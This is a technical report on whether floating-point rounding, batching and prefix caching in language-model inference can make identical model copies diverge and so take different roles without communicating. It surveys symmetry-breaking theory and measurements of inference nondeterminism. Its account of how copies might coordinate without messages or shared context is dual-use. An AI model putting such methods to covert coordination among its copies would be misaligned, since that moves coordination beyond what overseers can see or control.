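# Can numerical noise in language-model inference make identical copies take different roles?

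## Why identical copies need a difference before they can divide work

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how to continue it, a small piece at a time. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference. Companies that offer a model run many instances of it at once, all with the same weights (the numbers that training produced), and a user who starts ten agents from one instruction gets ten indistinguishable instances. In this report, *copies* are instances with the same weights, prompt and settings. If the settings exclude randomness, copies should write identical text. In practice their texts often differ because of small numerical variations in the hardware and in the software that serves the model. These variations, which engineers mostly treat as a nuisance, might be useful, since identical copies that must divide a task need some way to end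 up in different roles. Computer scientists call this problem *symmetry breaking*.

The smallest case has two identical copies and two jobs, A and B. Both copies get the same prompt, which contains a description of the jobs, a note that a second copy has the same prompt, and an instruction to get both jobs done. The copies cannot exchange messages. If the prompt fully determines each copy's answer, both pick the same job and the other job goes undone. Better reasoning does not help. If one copy picks B because it expects the other to pick A, the other will reason the same way and also pick B.

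*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies this situation as the XOR game, in which two players each choose one of two actions and both earn a reward of 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. Two players that share one deterministic policy always score 0, however long they train. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example, in which two identical robots stand between two charging bays that hold one robot each. The paper also cites news reports of driverless cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots, and attributes the deadlocks to the cars all running the same strategy.

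### Why trying again does not help

Letting the copies notice the clash and try again doesn't help them divide the work. Suppose that after every round each copy learns whether the other picked the same job. Write s₀ for a copy's state at the start, meaning everything in its context, and sₜ for its state after round t. Both copies have the same s₀ because they have the same prompt. If they have the same sₜ, they make the same next choice, because that choice depends only on the state. Both then get the same feedback, that they clashed. The new state depends only on the old state and the feedback, so sₜ₊₁ is also the same for both. By induction, the states never separate. The copies switch to B together, then perhaps back to A together. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that collide, correct in the same way and collide again.

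Exchanging messages does not by itself make identical copies differ, because two copies in equal states send each other the same message at the same moment and then continue in the same way. Dana Angluin proved the general result in 1980 for networks of processors without names. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell her argument with a ring of four processors that must elect one leader. Processors at opposite points of the ring are always in the same state, so when one declares itself leader, the one opposite does too. The algorithm therefore either elects two leaders or never finishes.

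Aspnes states the lemma in *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes. If a symmetric deterministic system starts with equivalent processes in equal states, it has a synchronous execution, in which all processes move in lockstep, where those equivalent processes stay in equal states. In other executions, processes that run at different speeds may well end up in different states, but no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that they will.

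### Ways to break the tie

The proof holds only if the copies run the same program, start in the same state and receive the same input at every round. If any of these differs between copies, they can behave differently.

Labels are the most direct remedy. If one prompt contains the number 1 and the other the number 2, a fixed rule such as "number 1 takes A" divides the work without randomness. But the label must be relevant to how the work is divided. When Yuan and colleagues named one agent Leader and the other Follower, the names alone did not stop the collisions, because neither word determines who takes which target.

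Different inputs also work, for instance when each copy is given a different document. The difference can be very small if something enlarges it. Qi and colleagues use a controller that gives each robot a continuous "opinion" about which side to take and updates it in response to the other robot's behaviour. Near a critical point, the dynamics are so sensitive that a slight imbalance grows until the two robots commit to opposite sides, without exchanging messages. This is compatible with Angluin's result because the controller amplifies an existing difference. By the induction above, two such robots with exactly equal states and readings would stay in equal states forever.

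Timing can also make copies differ, because a copy that acts first changes what the second finds, and the second can take whatever is left. But one copy has to go first, and Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents with no outside coordinator face the same problem in agreeing on an order. The evidence on timing from language models is suggestive at best. *DPBench* (2026) puts agents into the dining-philosophers puzzle, in which neighbours at a table compete for shared forks and nobody can eat if they all grab at once. Five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting simultaneously and without communication, deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs under the default prompt. They deadlocked in none of 20 runs with a prompt that asked them to randomise the timing of their commitments. However, that prompt also contained an asymmetric rule that left one particular philosopher with fewer meals, so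 timing may not explain the whole improvement.

The last remedy is *private randomness*, which means random bits that each copy draws independently. Each copy tosses its own coin and takes A on heads and B on tails, so half the time both jobs get done. If the copies learn about clashes and can toss again, the chance that they still clash halves with every round. Itai and Rodeh give each processor in the ring an independent random number generator for the same reason. In their simplest algorithm, each of the *a* remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and all of them count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes leader, several candidates go through to another phase, and if there are none, the phase is repeated. In a large ring this takes about 2.44 phases on average. Randomness cannot guarantee success within a fixed time. Aspnes explains that a method with such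 a guarantee would still succeed if one fixed all the coin flips in advance, and it would then be a deterministic method of the kind that Angluin ruled out.

Itai and Rodeh treat timing accidents separately from randomness. In their model of a ring without a common clock, a *schedule* determines when each message arrives. They average an algorithm's performance over its random numbers, which have a known distribution, but take the worst case over schedules. A schedule could be anything, including one that keeps the processors in step. Unpredictability is therefore a weaker property than an independent random draw by each copy, and noise in inference may be unpredictable without being independent across copies.

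### A coin that both copies can see

*Shared randomness*, meaning random bits that are the same for every copy, cannot by itself make identical copies take different roles. Suppose both copies see the same coin flip, and it lands heads. Under the rule "A on heads, B on tails", both take role A, and under the opposite rule, both take role B. A million shared bits would not help, because both copies would compute the same result from them.

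*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) shows how labels help identical copies divide work. It mentions copies of one AI model started from the same prompt as an example of the problem it studies. If the copies are numbered, they can all read the same random permutation of the jobs, with copy 1 taking the first entry, copy 2 the second, and so on, so no two take the same job. Without numbers, they would all take the same entry. If each copy has its own private source of randomness, they don't need labels, but two copies may still draw the same value, and then they need a way to find out.

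A more extreme case from Zhang and colleagues helps to isolate what is missing. Imagine a device that always hands 0 to one of two users and 1 to the other, at random. Neither user can send anything through it, so it carries no information between them, yet a single use separates them perfectly. For a plain division of labour, then, the copies can do without communication, provided that something reaches them differently. (The literature is not uniform in its terms. The "shared random bits" of Patil and colleagues are numbers that each agent draws privately and then broadcasts.)

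Mixed cases, where the randomness is neither all private nor all shared, matter for real machines. In *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021) connect each of several anonymous parties to one of a number of random sources and let them all write on a common board. The parties can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source serves exactly one party. Two parties on the same source stay in identical states, so neither can be the only leader, but a party with its own source can.

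Computers can share random numbers by accident because they usually get them from deterministic programs. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 devices, which were supposed to be independent, had generated the same random keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

The steps of inference show where a difference between copies could arise. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It generates each new token with one *forward pass*, a single run through the layers of the network. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) names two operations that dominate each layer: multiplication by large matrices of weights, and attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted combination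 of vectors from the tokens before it. At the end of the pass, every token in the vocabulary has a score, called its *logit*.

A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*. Say the next token is the choice of job, A has logit 2, B has logit 1, and everything else is negligible. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at T = 2 they are 62% and 38%, so a low temperature favours the leader and a high one evens things out.

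*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how a token is chosen with a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. *Sampling* is like throwing a dart at a random point on the line and choosing the token whose piece it hits. *Greedy decoding* always chooses the longest piece, which belongs to the token with the highest logit. Programmers also call greedy decoding temperature 0 by convention, since the sampling formula would divide by zero at that temperature.

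Under greedy decoding, both copies in the example take A. Under sampling at T = 1 with separate random draws, they take different jobs about 39% of the time. Ordinary sampling can therefore supply private randomness, as long as the draws are separate. The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose whole output follows from a starting number, the *seed*. Two copies with different seeds have private randomness for practical purposes. If they share a seed, they get the same draws, so sampling can't make them choose differently.

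The dart is also outside the network, and prompting a model to act randomly does not give it an internal source of randomness. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) told models to act with a stated probability. They chose the more likely option every time, sometimes after computing the probability correctly, and one reply explained, "I have no random number generator here".

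However the token is chosen, the model adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. If two copies differ in one token, their inputs differ from then on. Like the robots' opinion dynamics, text generation can enlarge a difference once one exists.

Inference has two phases. In *prefill*, as Ramani and Tantawi describe it, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores two vectors for each, a key and a value, in the *key-value cache* so that later steps don't have to recompute them. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token per pass, and attention reads the whole cache each time. A decode pass for a single user does little arithmetic relative to the amount of data it fetches from memory. Servers therefore group tokens from many requests into a *batch* and process them in one pass, loading the weights once for all of them.

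In *dynamic batching*, a server groups whatever requests are present. Modern servers mostly use a version called continuous batching, in which a finished request can leave and a waiting one can join between any two passes. So a copy may be batched with different requests from one token to the next.

In theory, other requests in a batch don't affect a copy's output, because their text does not enter the formula for its logits. On a real chip they can matter, because the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test with the model Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding. The same prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. The output in the batch of 8 diverged from the run-alone output at token 58, while the outputs in the other batches matched it. This shows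 that divergence can happen, but one prompt in one sweep is not enough to estimate how often. The test also compared copies in different batches, so it does not show whether eight copies in the same batch would differ from each other, as a team of copies would need to.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that every operation in a model's forward pass is deterministic, and that the server's forward pass as a whole can fairly be called deterministic. The results are still nondeterministic to users, because the server's input is the entire batch and each user controls only one request in it. The rest of the batch is a hidden input that varies with other people's traffic. In the terms used above, this is a difference of input and timing, closer to Itai and Rodeh's schedule than to a coin flip. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me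 Death?*, found that greedy outputs still changed with the batch size and the hardware when the prompt and seed were fixed.

So runs that should be identical sometimes differ, even though nobody gave them different labels, separate documents or a coin to flip. Can these unplanned differences serve as private randomness? They would have to arise independently in each copy, provide enough of it, and appear by the time the copies have to choose.

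## How rounding, reduction order and batching change a model's numbers

Identical copies of a model can compute different logits because computers round their results and do not always add the same numbers in the same order. Computers store these numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fixed number of significant bits. When a result needs more bits than the format has, the computer rounds it to a neighbouring number that fits.

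An FP32 number takes up 32 bits, and a BF16 or FP16 number takes up 16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* lists how many of those bits hold significant digits: 7 in BF16, 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. The first significant bit of a binary number is normally 1, so the formats don't store it, and the real precision is one bit higher, at 8, 11 and 24 bits. BF16 is the least precise of the three and a common choice for inference.

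With 8 significant bits, BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but only every second one from there to 512. It has no 257. If a computer adds 1 to 256 in BF16, the exact answer lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 can represent. So

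(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Floating-point addition is not *associative*, which means that the grouping of the terms can affect the total. In FP16, rounding makes 2,048 + 1 equal 2,048. FP32 first makes this error at 16,777,216.

The order of addition can change a total even when the numbers are small. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is the next BF16 number above 1, about 1.008. If 1 is added second, rounding removes each small number and the total is exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total for these numbers, but that isn't always true for others. The effect also occurs in a 64-bit format. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that cancel to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

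Models seldom run a long sum entirely in BF16. On the NVIDIA GPUs examined in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a matrix multiplication accumulates its sums in FP32 and rounds each finished total to BF16 before the next operation reads it. The order of addition then affects only the last bits of the FP32 total. Rounding to BF16 usually hides this difference, but it can also magnify it. For example, totals of 256.99997 and 257.00003 differ by 0.00006, but they round to 256 and 258 in BF16, so the next operation starts from inputs that differ by 2.

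### Where a model adds many numbers

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Attention adds up vectors from all the earlier tokens, and also the weights it gives them. Normalization, which keeps the numbers in a layer at a steady scale, usually divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, which requires a sum over the whole vector. Splitting a model across several GPUs with *tensor parallelism* adds another kind of sum. Each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of each total, and an operation called *all-reduce* adds the parts and gives every GPU the result.

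A *kernel* is the program that carries out one such operation on a GPU, and its *reduction order* is the order in which it combines the terms of a sum. A tree can represent this order, with the terms as leaves and each addition as a fork.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a small example to show how the reduction tree can change. A kernel adds the four numbers a, b, c and d in each row of a table, on a chip with two processors. If the table has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. If it has only one row, that method would leave a processor idle, so the kernel gives each processor half the row and then adds the two results, (a + b) + (c + d). Both methods are correct, and each is the faster one for its table. But if the row is 256, 1, 1, 1 and the processors round to BF16 after every step, the total is 256 when the row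 is one of four and 258 when it is alone.

Real GPUs have many more processors (114 in one version of NVIDIA's H100), so idle processors are a common problem. For matrix multiplication, a kernel normally cuts the output into square tiles and gives each tile to one processor. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is cut into tiles of 128 by 128, which makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep every processor busy. The remedy is *split-K*, where K is the conventional name for the number of terms in each sum. Several processors share a tile, each adds up a portion of the terms, and a further step combines the results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the shape of the matrices determines whether a kernel splits the sums and into how many portions, and each choice gives a different tree of additions.

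Attention has a counterpart called *split-KV*. During decode, each request contributes one new token, so there are few separate sums to distribute among processors, but each sum runs over all the cached keys and values. The kernel therefore splits the cache into pieces and assigns one to each processor. If 1,000 cached tokens are split into four pieces, each processor handles 250. Splitting them into five pieces would give each processor 200 and group the additions differently.

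The hardware determines the smallest groups in which numbers are added. GPUs multiply matrices with circuits called tensor cores. According to Cankaya, a tensor core on NVIDIA's A100 chip adds eight products to a running total in a single step. Software can't change the order of additions within that step, only how the steps are combined.

### Do racing threads cause the noise?

For years, the usual explanation of differing outputs was a race between GPU threads. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if several add their results to one running total as soon as they finish, the reduction order depends on which thread finishes first. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of a sum to thread scheduling in this way. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted on his blog that he and many others had believed much the same. Such a race would help copies that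 need to differ, because each would have its own unpredictable physical source of randomness, much like a private coin.

In September 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab published a simple test of that explanation. His code fills two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices with random BF16 numbers, multiplies them on a GPU, and repeats the multiplication 1,000 times. Every product matches the first in every bit, even though the GPU uses many threads and rounds throughout.

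A race can only affect a sum if the kernel uses an *atomic add*, an instruction that lets many processors add to the same place in memory. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in what order. He gives two reasons why inference kernels rarely need the instruction. A batch usually has enough rows for each processor to add up whole rows by itself. When it doesn't, a programmer can split a sum of a hundred numbers into five sums of twenty and combine the partial sums in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. The common exception in language models is the backward pass of attention, which is a step in training.

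NVIDIA's documentation supports He. A thread on the company's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes NVIDIA's statement on cuBLAS, its library of matrix routines. Any one version gives the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, but another version may give different ones. For a separate family of summation routines, NVIDIA offers three levels of determinism. At the lowest level, a sum may change slightly with every call. At the middle level, it stays the same on one GPU but may change on another. At the highest level, it stays the same across GPUs.

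Races still occur on some servers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a classic form of split-K that merges its portions with atomic adds, so the order can change from run to run. Cankaya looked for such cases by repeatedly running models from five families on unmodified inference software. Under fixed conditions, the results were bit-for-bit identical, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. One of these, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, gave repeatable results with one kernel and varying results with another, whose source code contains atomic adds. The order in such a kernel depends on memory delays, clock speeds and the temperature of the chip. Copies on such a server would have something close to a physical source of randomness, but Cankaya found that atomic adds have become rare in modern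 inference software. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also calls them uncommon in the forward pass and treats changes in the batch as the central problem.

### How other people's requests select the reduction order

Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic, but those in a forward pass normally are not. Thinking Machines Lab instead attributes the variation that users see to the rest of the batch, which acts as a hidden input.

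The second test by He isolates the effect of the batch. It multiplies a single row of numbers by a large matrix, then multiplies the same row again as the first of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic, the other rows can't affect the first row's result, but on the GPU the two results differed by as much as 1,669.25. This figure doesn't indicate the size of the effect in a real model, because the sums in this test contain huge positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, which makes rounding errors look large. Both results are exactly repeatable. They differ because the number of rows led the library to add the terms in a different order.

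The content of the other requests in a batch does not seem to matter. Cankaya kept the first request unchanged and varied its neighbours, and their text did not affect the first request's numbers in any experiment. The size of the batch generally did, though not at every step. Batches of four and five sometimes gave the same bits because the library used the same reduction order for both. In prefill, batch size stopped mattering once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, probably because a long prompt keeps the GPU busy by itself and the library uses one method for all batch sizes. In decode, different batch sizes gave the same bits less often as the text grew. Two copies in batches of different sizes can therefore compute different numbers, but they don't always.

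*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces how the batch affects the arithmetic. Before each operation, the inference engine uses properties of the batch to select a kernel and its settings. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, these properties determine the number of splits and the tile width. With several GPUs, the number of bytes the batch has to send determines the all-reduce method. The division between prefill and decode also affects the arithmetic. If a server prefills 100 tokens of a text and then generates 50, it groups the keys differently than if it had prefilled all 150.

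These choices alone can change a model's answers. Xin and colleagues ran SGLang, a popular inference engine, on the 1,319 school math problems of the GSM8K benchmark with greedy decoding, varying only the server load. The answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%.

Nobody can tell from the source code which choices will change a model's numbers, so they have to be tested. For one model, Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths in the attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens). For another, 18 settings of one layer all gave exactly the same bits as a reference setting. They estimate that testing the 18,472 configurations of FlashAttention-3 alone would take a machine with four GPUs almost five days.

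### Batch invariance and position invariance

Two properties of kernels determine what a batch can do to a request. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it gives a request bit-identical results whatever the size and content of its batch. It is *position-invariant* if the result is the same wherever the request sits in a batch of fixed size. Zhao and colleagues define both formally. Let Fₙ(X) be the kernel's results for a batch X of n requests, and Fₙ(X)ᵢ the result for the request xᵢ in position i. Batch invariance means that

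xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

for any two batches X and X′, of any sizes n and m, and any positions i and j. Position invariance means that

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X)

for every permutation P, so that reordering the requests reorders the results and does nothing else. A batch-invariant kernel is always position-invariant, but the reverse does not hold, because a kernel can treat all the rows of a batch alike and still treat a batch of 8 differently from a batch of 32.

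Most common kernels are of this in-between kind, as Gond and colleagues found when they classified the main operations of inference:

| Operation | Kernel | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | No | Yes |
| Attention | FlashAttention-3, without splitting the keys and values | Yes | Yes |
| Sum across GPUs | Multimem all-reduce (CUDA 13.0 or later) | Yes | Yes |
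| Sum across GPUs | Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| Sum across GPUs | Tree all-reduce, with particular settings | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization | RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Normalization | RMSNorm fused with the addition that follows a layer | No | Yes |

Ring all-reduce is the exception that has neither property. The software arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts the data into blocks. The sum for each block starts at a different GPU and moves around the ring, so requests in different blocks have their partial sums added in different orders. Suppose four GPUs hold the partial sums 256, 1, 1 and 1 and add in BF16. If the sum starts at the first GPU, the result is 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 each time. If it starts at the second GPU, the three 1s add up to 3 before reaching the 256, and 3 + 256 rounds to 260.

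Zhao and colleagues classify the kernels in their own system and agree with this table, but they add a second exception. Attention *with* split-KV is neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant, because the cuts can fall in different places for different requests. Thinking Machines Lab adds a third, stream-K matrix multiplication, which splits the sums differently in different parts of the output. With any other kernel in the table, copies in the same batch get the same numbers. Engineers who want the same numbers across different batches can write batch-invariant kernels, which are somewhat slower.

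### GPU type, GPU count and expert layers

Hardware also affects the numbers, but in a fixed way. Cankaya found that two cards of the same model, rented from different companies, gave identical results. Different GPU models give different results because their tensor cores add different numbers of products at a time and their circuits approximate functions such as the exponential differently. Software updates can also change the results. Moving from version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to an early release of version 12 changed a language model's internal vectors by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

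The number of GPUs can change the result when they split a sum between them, because it changes the order of addition. With two GPUs, each adds up half the terms, and with four, each adds up a quarter. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) therefore fixes the order of addition both inside each GPU and between GPUs to get the same bits for any number of them. If each GPU instead holds complete layers and passes its results to the next, no sum is split between GPUs. Cankaya found that spreading a model over one, two or four chips in this way made no difference.

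Yuan and colleagues compared twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one model, the probability of the top token varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones, especially in BF16. In Cankaya's rough ranking, the number format affects a model's numbers most, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU type. Batch size, which changes from moment to moment, comes last along with the number of GPUs.

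Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a small router network scores subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last bits can send a token to a different expert. Batch size can also affect the result directly, because the engine chooses the expert layer's settings by the number of tokens in the batch. How much this matters depends on the model. The 18 settings that Xin and colleagues found to agree in every bit were settings for this layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the choice had no effect there.

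### Prefix caching

With *prefix caching*, a server saves the keys and values from earlier requests and reuses them when a new request starts with the same tokens. Most major inference engines do this by default. It saves the most work for agents, which send their whole transcript back to the model at every step. The saved keys and values would equal fresh ones in exact arithmetic, but in practice they can differ because the server may have computed them in passes of a different size, and so in a different reduction order.

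Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured how often this changes what an agent does. To exclude the other sources of variation, Patodiya used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and sent one request at a time so that no request shared a batch. The experiment used 80 episodes, averaging about ten requests each, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated software over several turns. Patodiya ran all 80 with each of ten combinations of engine, model and number format, twice with caching off and twice with it on.

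With caching off, the second run differed from the first in 0 of 800 episodes, and the log-probabilities of all 277,280 tokens were identical. With caching on, the trajectory of an agent using the model Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp engine differed from the uncached one in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and in 75.0% with weights compressed to about four bits. Across all ten combinations, the share ranged from 36.2% to 91.2%. These figures come from a single order of episodes. In a later, better controlled series with ten random orders, the averages were 37.4% at 16 bits and 82.5% at about four bits.

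The length of an episode explains much of this. On single mathematics problems with 16-bit weights, caching changed the output for 3.5% of problems, but an episode chains many requests, and one changed token can alter every request after it. The first difference typically came in the opening exchanges. Caching didn't make the answers measurably worse. Across 1,300 comparisons on mathematics problems, 20 answers changed between right and wrong, and the cached version was right in 13 of them and wrong in 7.

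Caching has a larger effect with compressed weights mostly because of the way llama.cpp computes with them. Patodiya found that, in the median case, caching changed the gap between the two highest logits by 0.028 at 16 bits and by 0.16 at four bits, while near-ties between the top two tokens were about equally common in both formats. When Patodiya expanded the compressed weights back to 16 bits and ran them with the 16-bit kernels, caching changed 33.4% of trajectories, compared with 81.9% for the compressed version on the same orders. The llama.cpp kernels for compressed weights also round intermediate results to 8 bits, and the engine switches kernels when it processes more than eight tokens at once. Patodiya did not determine which of the two is responsible, and other engines may behave differently.

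All of this variation was deterministic. Patodiya served 100 mathematics problems in each of twelve sessions, three for each of four number formats, and restored the cache to a known state for each problem. The cached and uncached versions then each repeated their own results exactly, but they differed from each other on 2 of the 100 problems at 16 bits and on 43 at four bits. These counts were the same in each format's three sessions.

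When repeated runs with caching differed, the cause was what the server had processed before. By default, llama.cpp also stores whole earlier conversations and reuses the one most similar to the new request. With this store switched on, repeating the four-bit run changed 31 of 80 trajectories. With it off, the repeat changed only the first episode, which had started from an empty cache in the original run but not in the repeat. A freshly started server that received the same episodes in the same order reproduced every token.

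These experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU. Patodiya did not test large commercial services, where other users also affect what is in the cache. If ten copies with the same prompt start one after another, the first has to compute the prompt and the other nine can read it from the cache. The results suggest that this may set the first copy apart, but it would not make the other nine differ from one another.

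### A hidden input that nobody draws at random

Cankaya built a program that predicts inference noise, which would be impossible if the noise were truly random. The program runs on a CPU and imitates every rounding step of a GPU and its software. Its results exactly matched a real GPU's on all 71 million intermediate numbers compared, which came from the attention part of the model Qwen3-4B for a text of 4,000 tokens. To reproduce results like this, one needs to know the type of GPU, the weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at every forward pass. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, one also needs the lengths of the texts. Of these, only the details of the batch change while a server is running. With prefix caching, one also needs to know the contents of the cache, according to Patodiya's results.

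Xin and colleagues put the same point in a formula. Without one term, for settings that their own system holds fixed, it reads

y = F(x, s; M, D; B).

Here y is the output, x the prompt, s the seed, M the model and D the deployment (hardware and software). B is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests, this request's position among them and any cached data it uses. A request contains x and sometimes s, but never B.

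The noise is therefore a deterministic function of server state outside the request. Copies have the same x, s and M by definition. If they also run on the same kind of deployment, only B can make their logits differ, except in the rare kernels that use atomic adds. A user can't predict B, but it is not drawn independently for each copy. Two copies with the same B compute bitwise identical logits, and even different values of B can lead to the same reduction order.

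## How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Copies with slightly different logits often write exactly the same text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference affects the text only if it changes which token ranks first. At most steps, the top token leads by far more than rounding can alter. Copies diverge at steps where two tokens nearly tie for first place.

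Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities from one such step, where the texts from two BF16 runs of one model on the same question first differed. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so the text continued with "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the text continued with "have".

The gap between the highest and second-highest logits is the *top-two margin*. By the softmax formula at T = 1, it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the first run it was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, and in the second it was practically zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two logits lay in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would explain the whole change.

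The *divergence point* is the first token at which two runs differ. After that token, the runs have different inputs, and their logits differ by far more than rounding error.

### What makes a token flip

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip, meaning a change of the top token. Suppose the leading token has logit z₁ and a competitor has logit zᵥ, and rounding changes them by Δ₁ and Δᵥ. The competitor overtakes the leader if and only if

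Δᵥ − Δ₁ > z₁ − zᵥ.

The right side is the leader's original lead over the competitor, and the left side is how much rounding reduces that lead. If rounding raises both logits equally, the lead doesn't change.

A flip could come from an unusually large rounding error or from an unusually small margin. To find out which, Du and colleagues ran 100 GSM8K problems through TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, once in BF16 and once in FP16. The two texts differed on 59 problems. At the divergence point, the internal vectors of the two runs were no further apart than at comparable steps of the 41 problems where the texts agreed (a distance of 1.02 against 1.14 in the last layer). But the margins were about 0.04 at the divergence points and 5.7 at the comparable steps. In 30 of the 59 cases, the two leading logits tied exactly in BF16.

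These near ties reflect a token ranking that is often still unsettled late in the network. Du and colleagues converted each layer's vectors into logits to see which token ranked first at that layer. Three layers before the end, the final top token already ranked first in 76% of the problems where the texts agreed, but in only 34% of those where they diverged.

When tokens tie exactly, the sampler that Gond and colleagues use picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so two copies with the same tie pick the same token.

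### A model of the flip chance

A short calculation connects the size of the noise to the chance of a flip. Let m be the top-two margin at a step, with probability density f, and let d be the change that a different reduction order makes to it. Assume that d is symmetric around zero and independent of m. The top token flips when d is below −m, so the flip chance per token is

h = ∫₀^∞ f(m) · P(d < −m) dm.

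Rounding changes are small, so only margins near zero contribute, and there f(m) is close to f(0). With f(0) outside the integral, what remains is the average size of the negative part of d. By symmetry, this is half the mean of |d|:

h ≈ f(0) · E|d| / 2.

The flip chance h is therefore proportional to the size of the noise and to how common near ties are. If h is the same at every token, two runs still agree after T tokens with probability (1 − h)^T, and they write about 1/h tokens on average before they differ.

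In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects the logits of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They ran fixed passages through the model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the logits at 32,640 steps. As a check, they ran the passages alone a second time, and no top token changed. In FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 steps (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 steps (4.3%) with a margin below 0.05.

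From these counts, f(0) is about 0.043/0.05, or 0.86. Half of the changes to the margin were exactly zero because the error was too small to survive rounding. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0078 and the standard deviation was 0.0105, so the mean of |d| is between 0.0039 and 0.0074. The formula therefore predicts between 54 and 104 flips. The experiment had 62, and a second FP16 run on another type of GPU had 45.

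In BF16 the noise was eight times as large, as expected for a format with three fewer bits of precision. Here the formula predicts 440 to 830 flips, but there were only 320. Larger noise can also overturn larger margins, which are less common than the formula assumes, and this probably explains at least part of the gap. In FP32 there were no flips.

Apart from the number format, little affected the size of the noise. Batches of 2 and 64 produced noise within about 3% of each other, and position in the text changed it by about 5%. So some tokens flip more easily than others mainly because their margins are smaller.

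The table shows how quickly two runs separate if h is 0.2% or 1%, close to the rates Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in FP16 and BF16.

| Tokens written | Chance that the texts still match, h = 0.2% | Chance that the texts still match, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 20 | 96% | 82% |
| 100 | 82% | 37% |
| 500 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | below 0.01% | practically zero |

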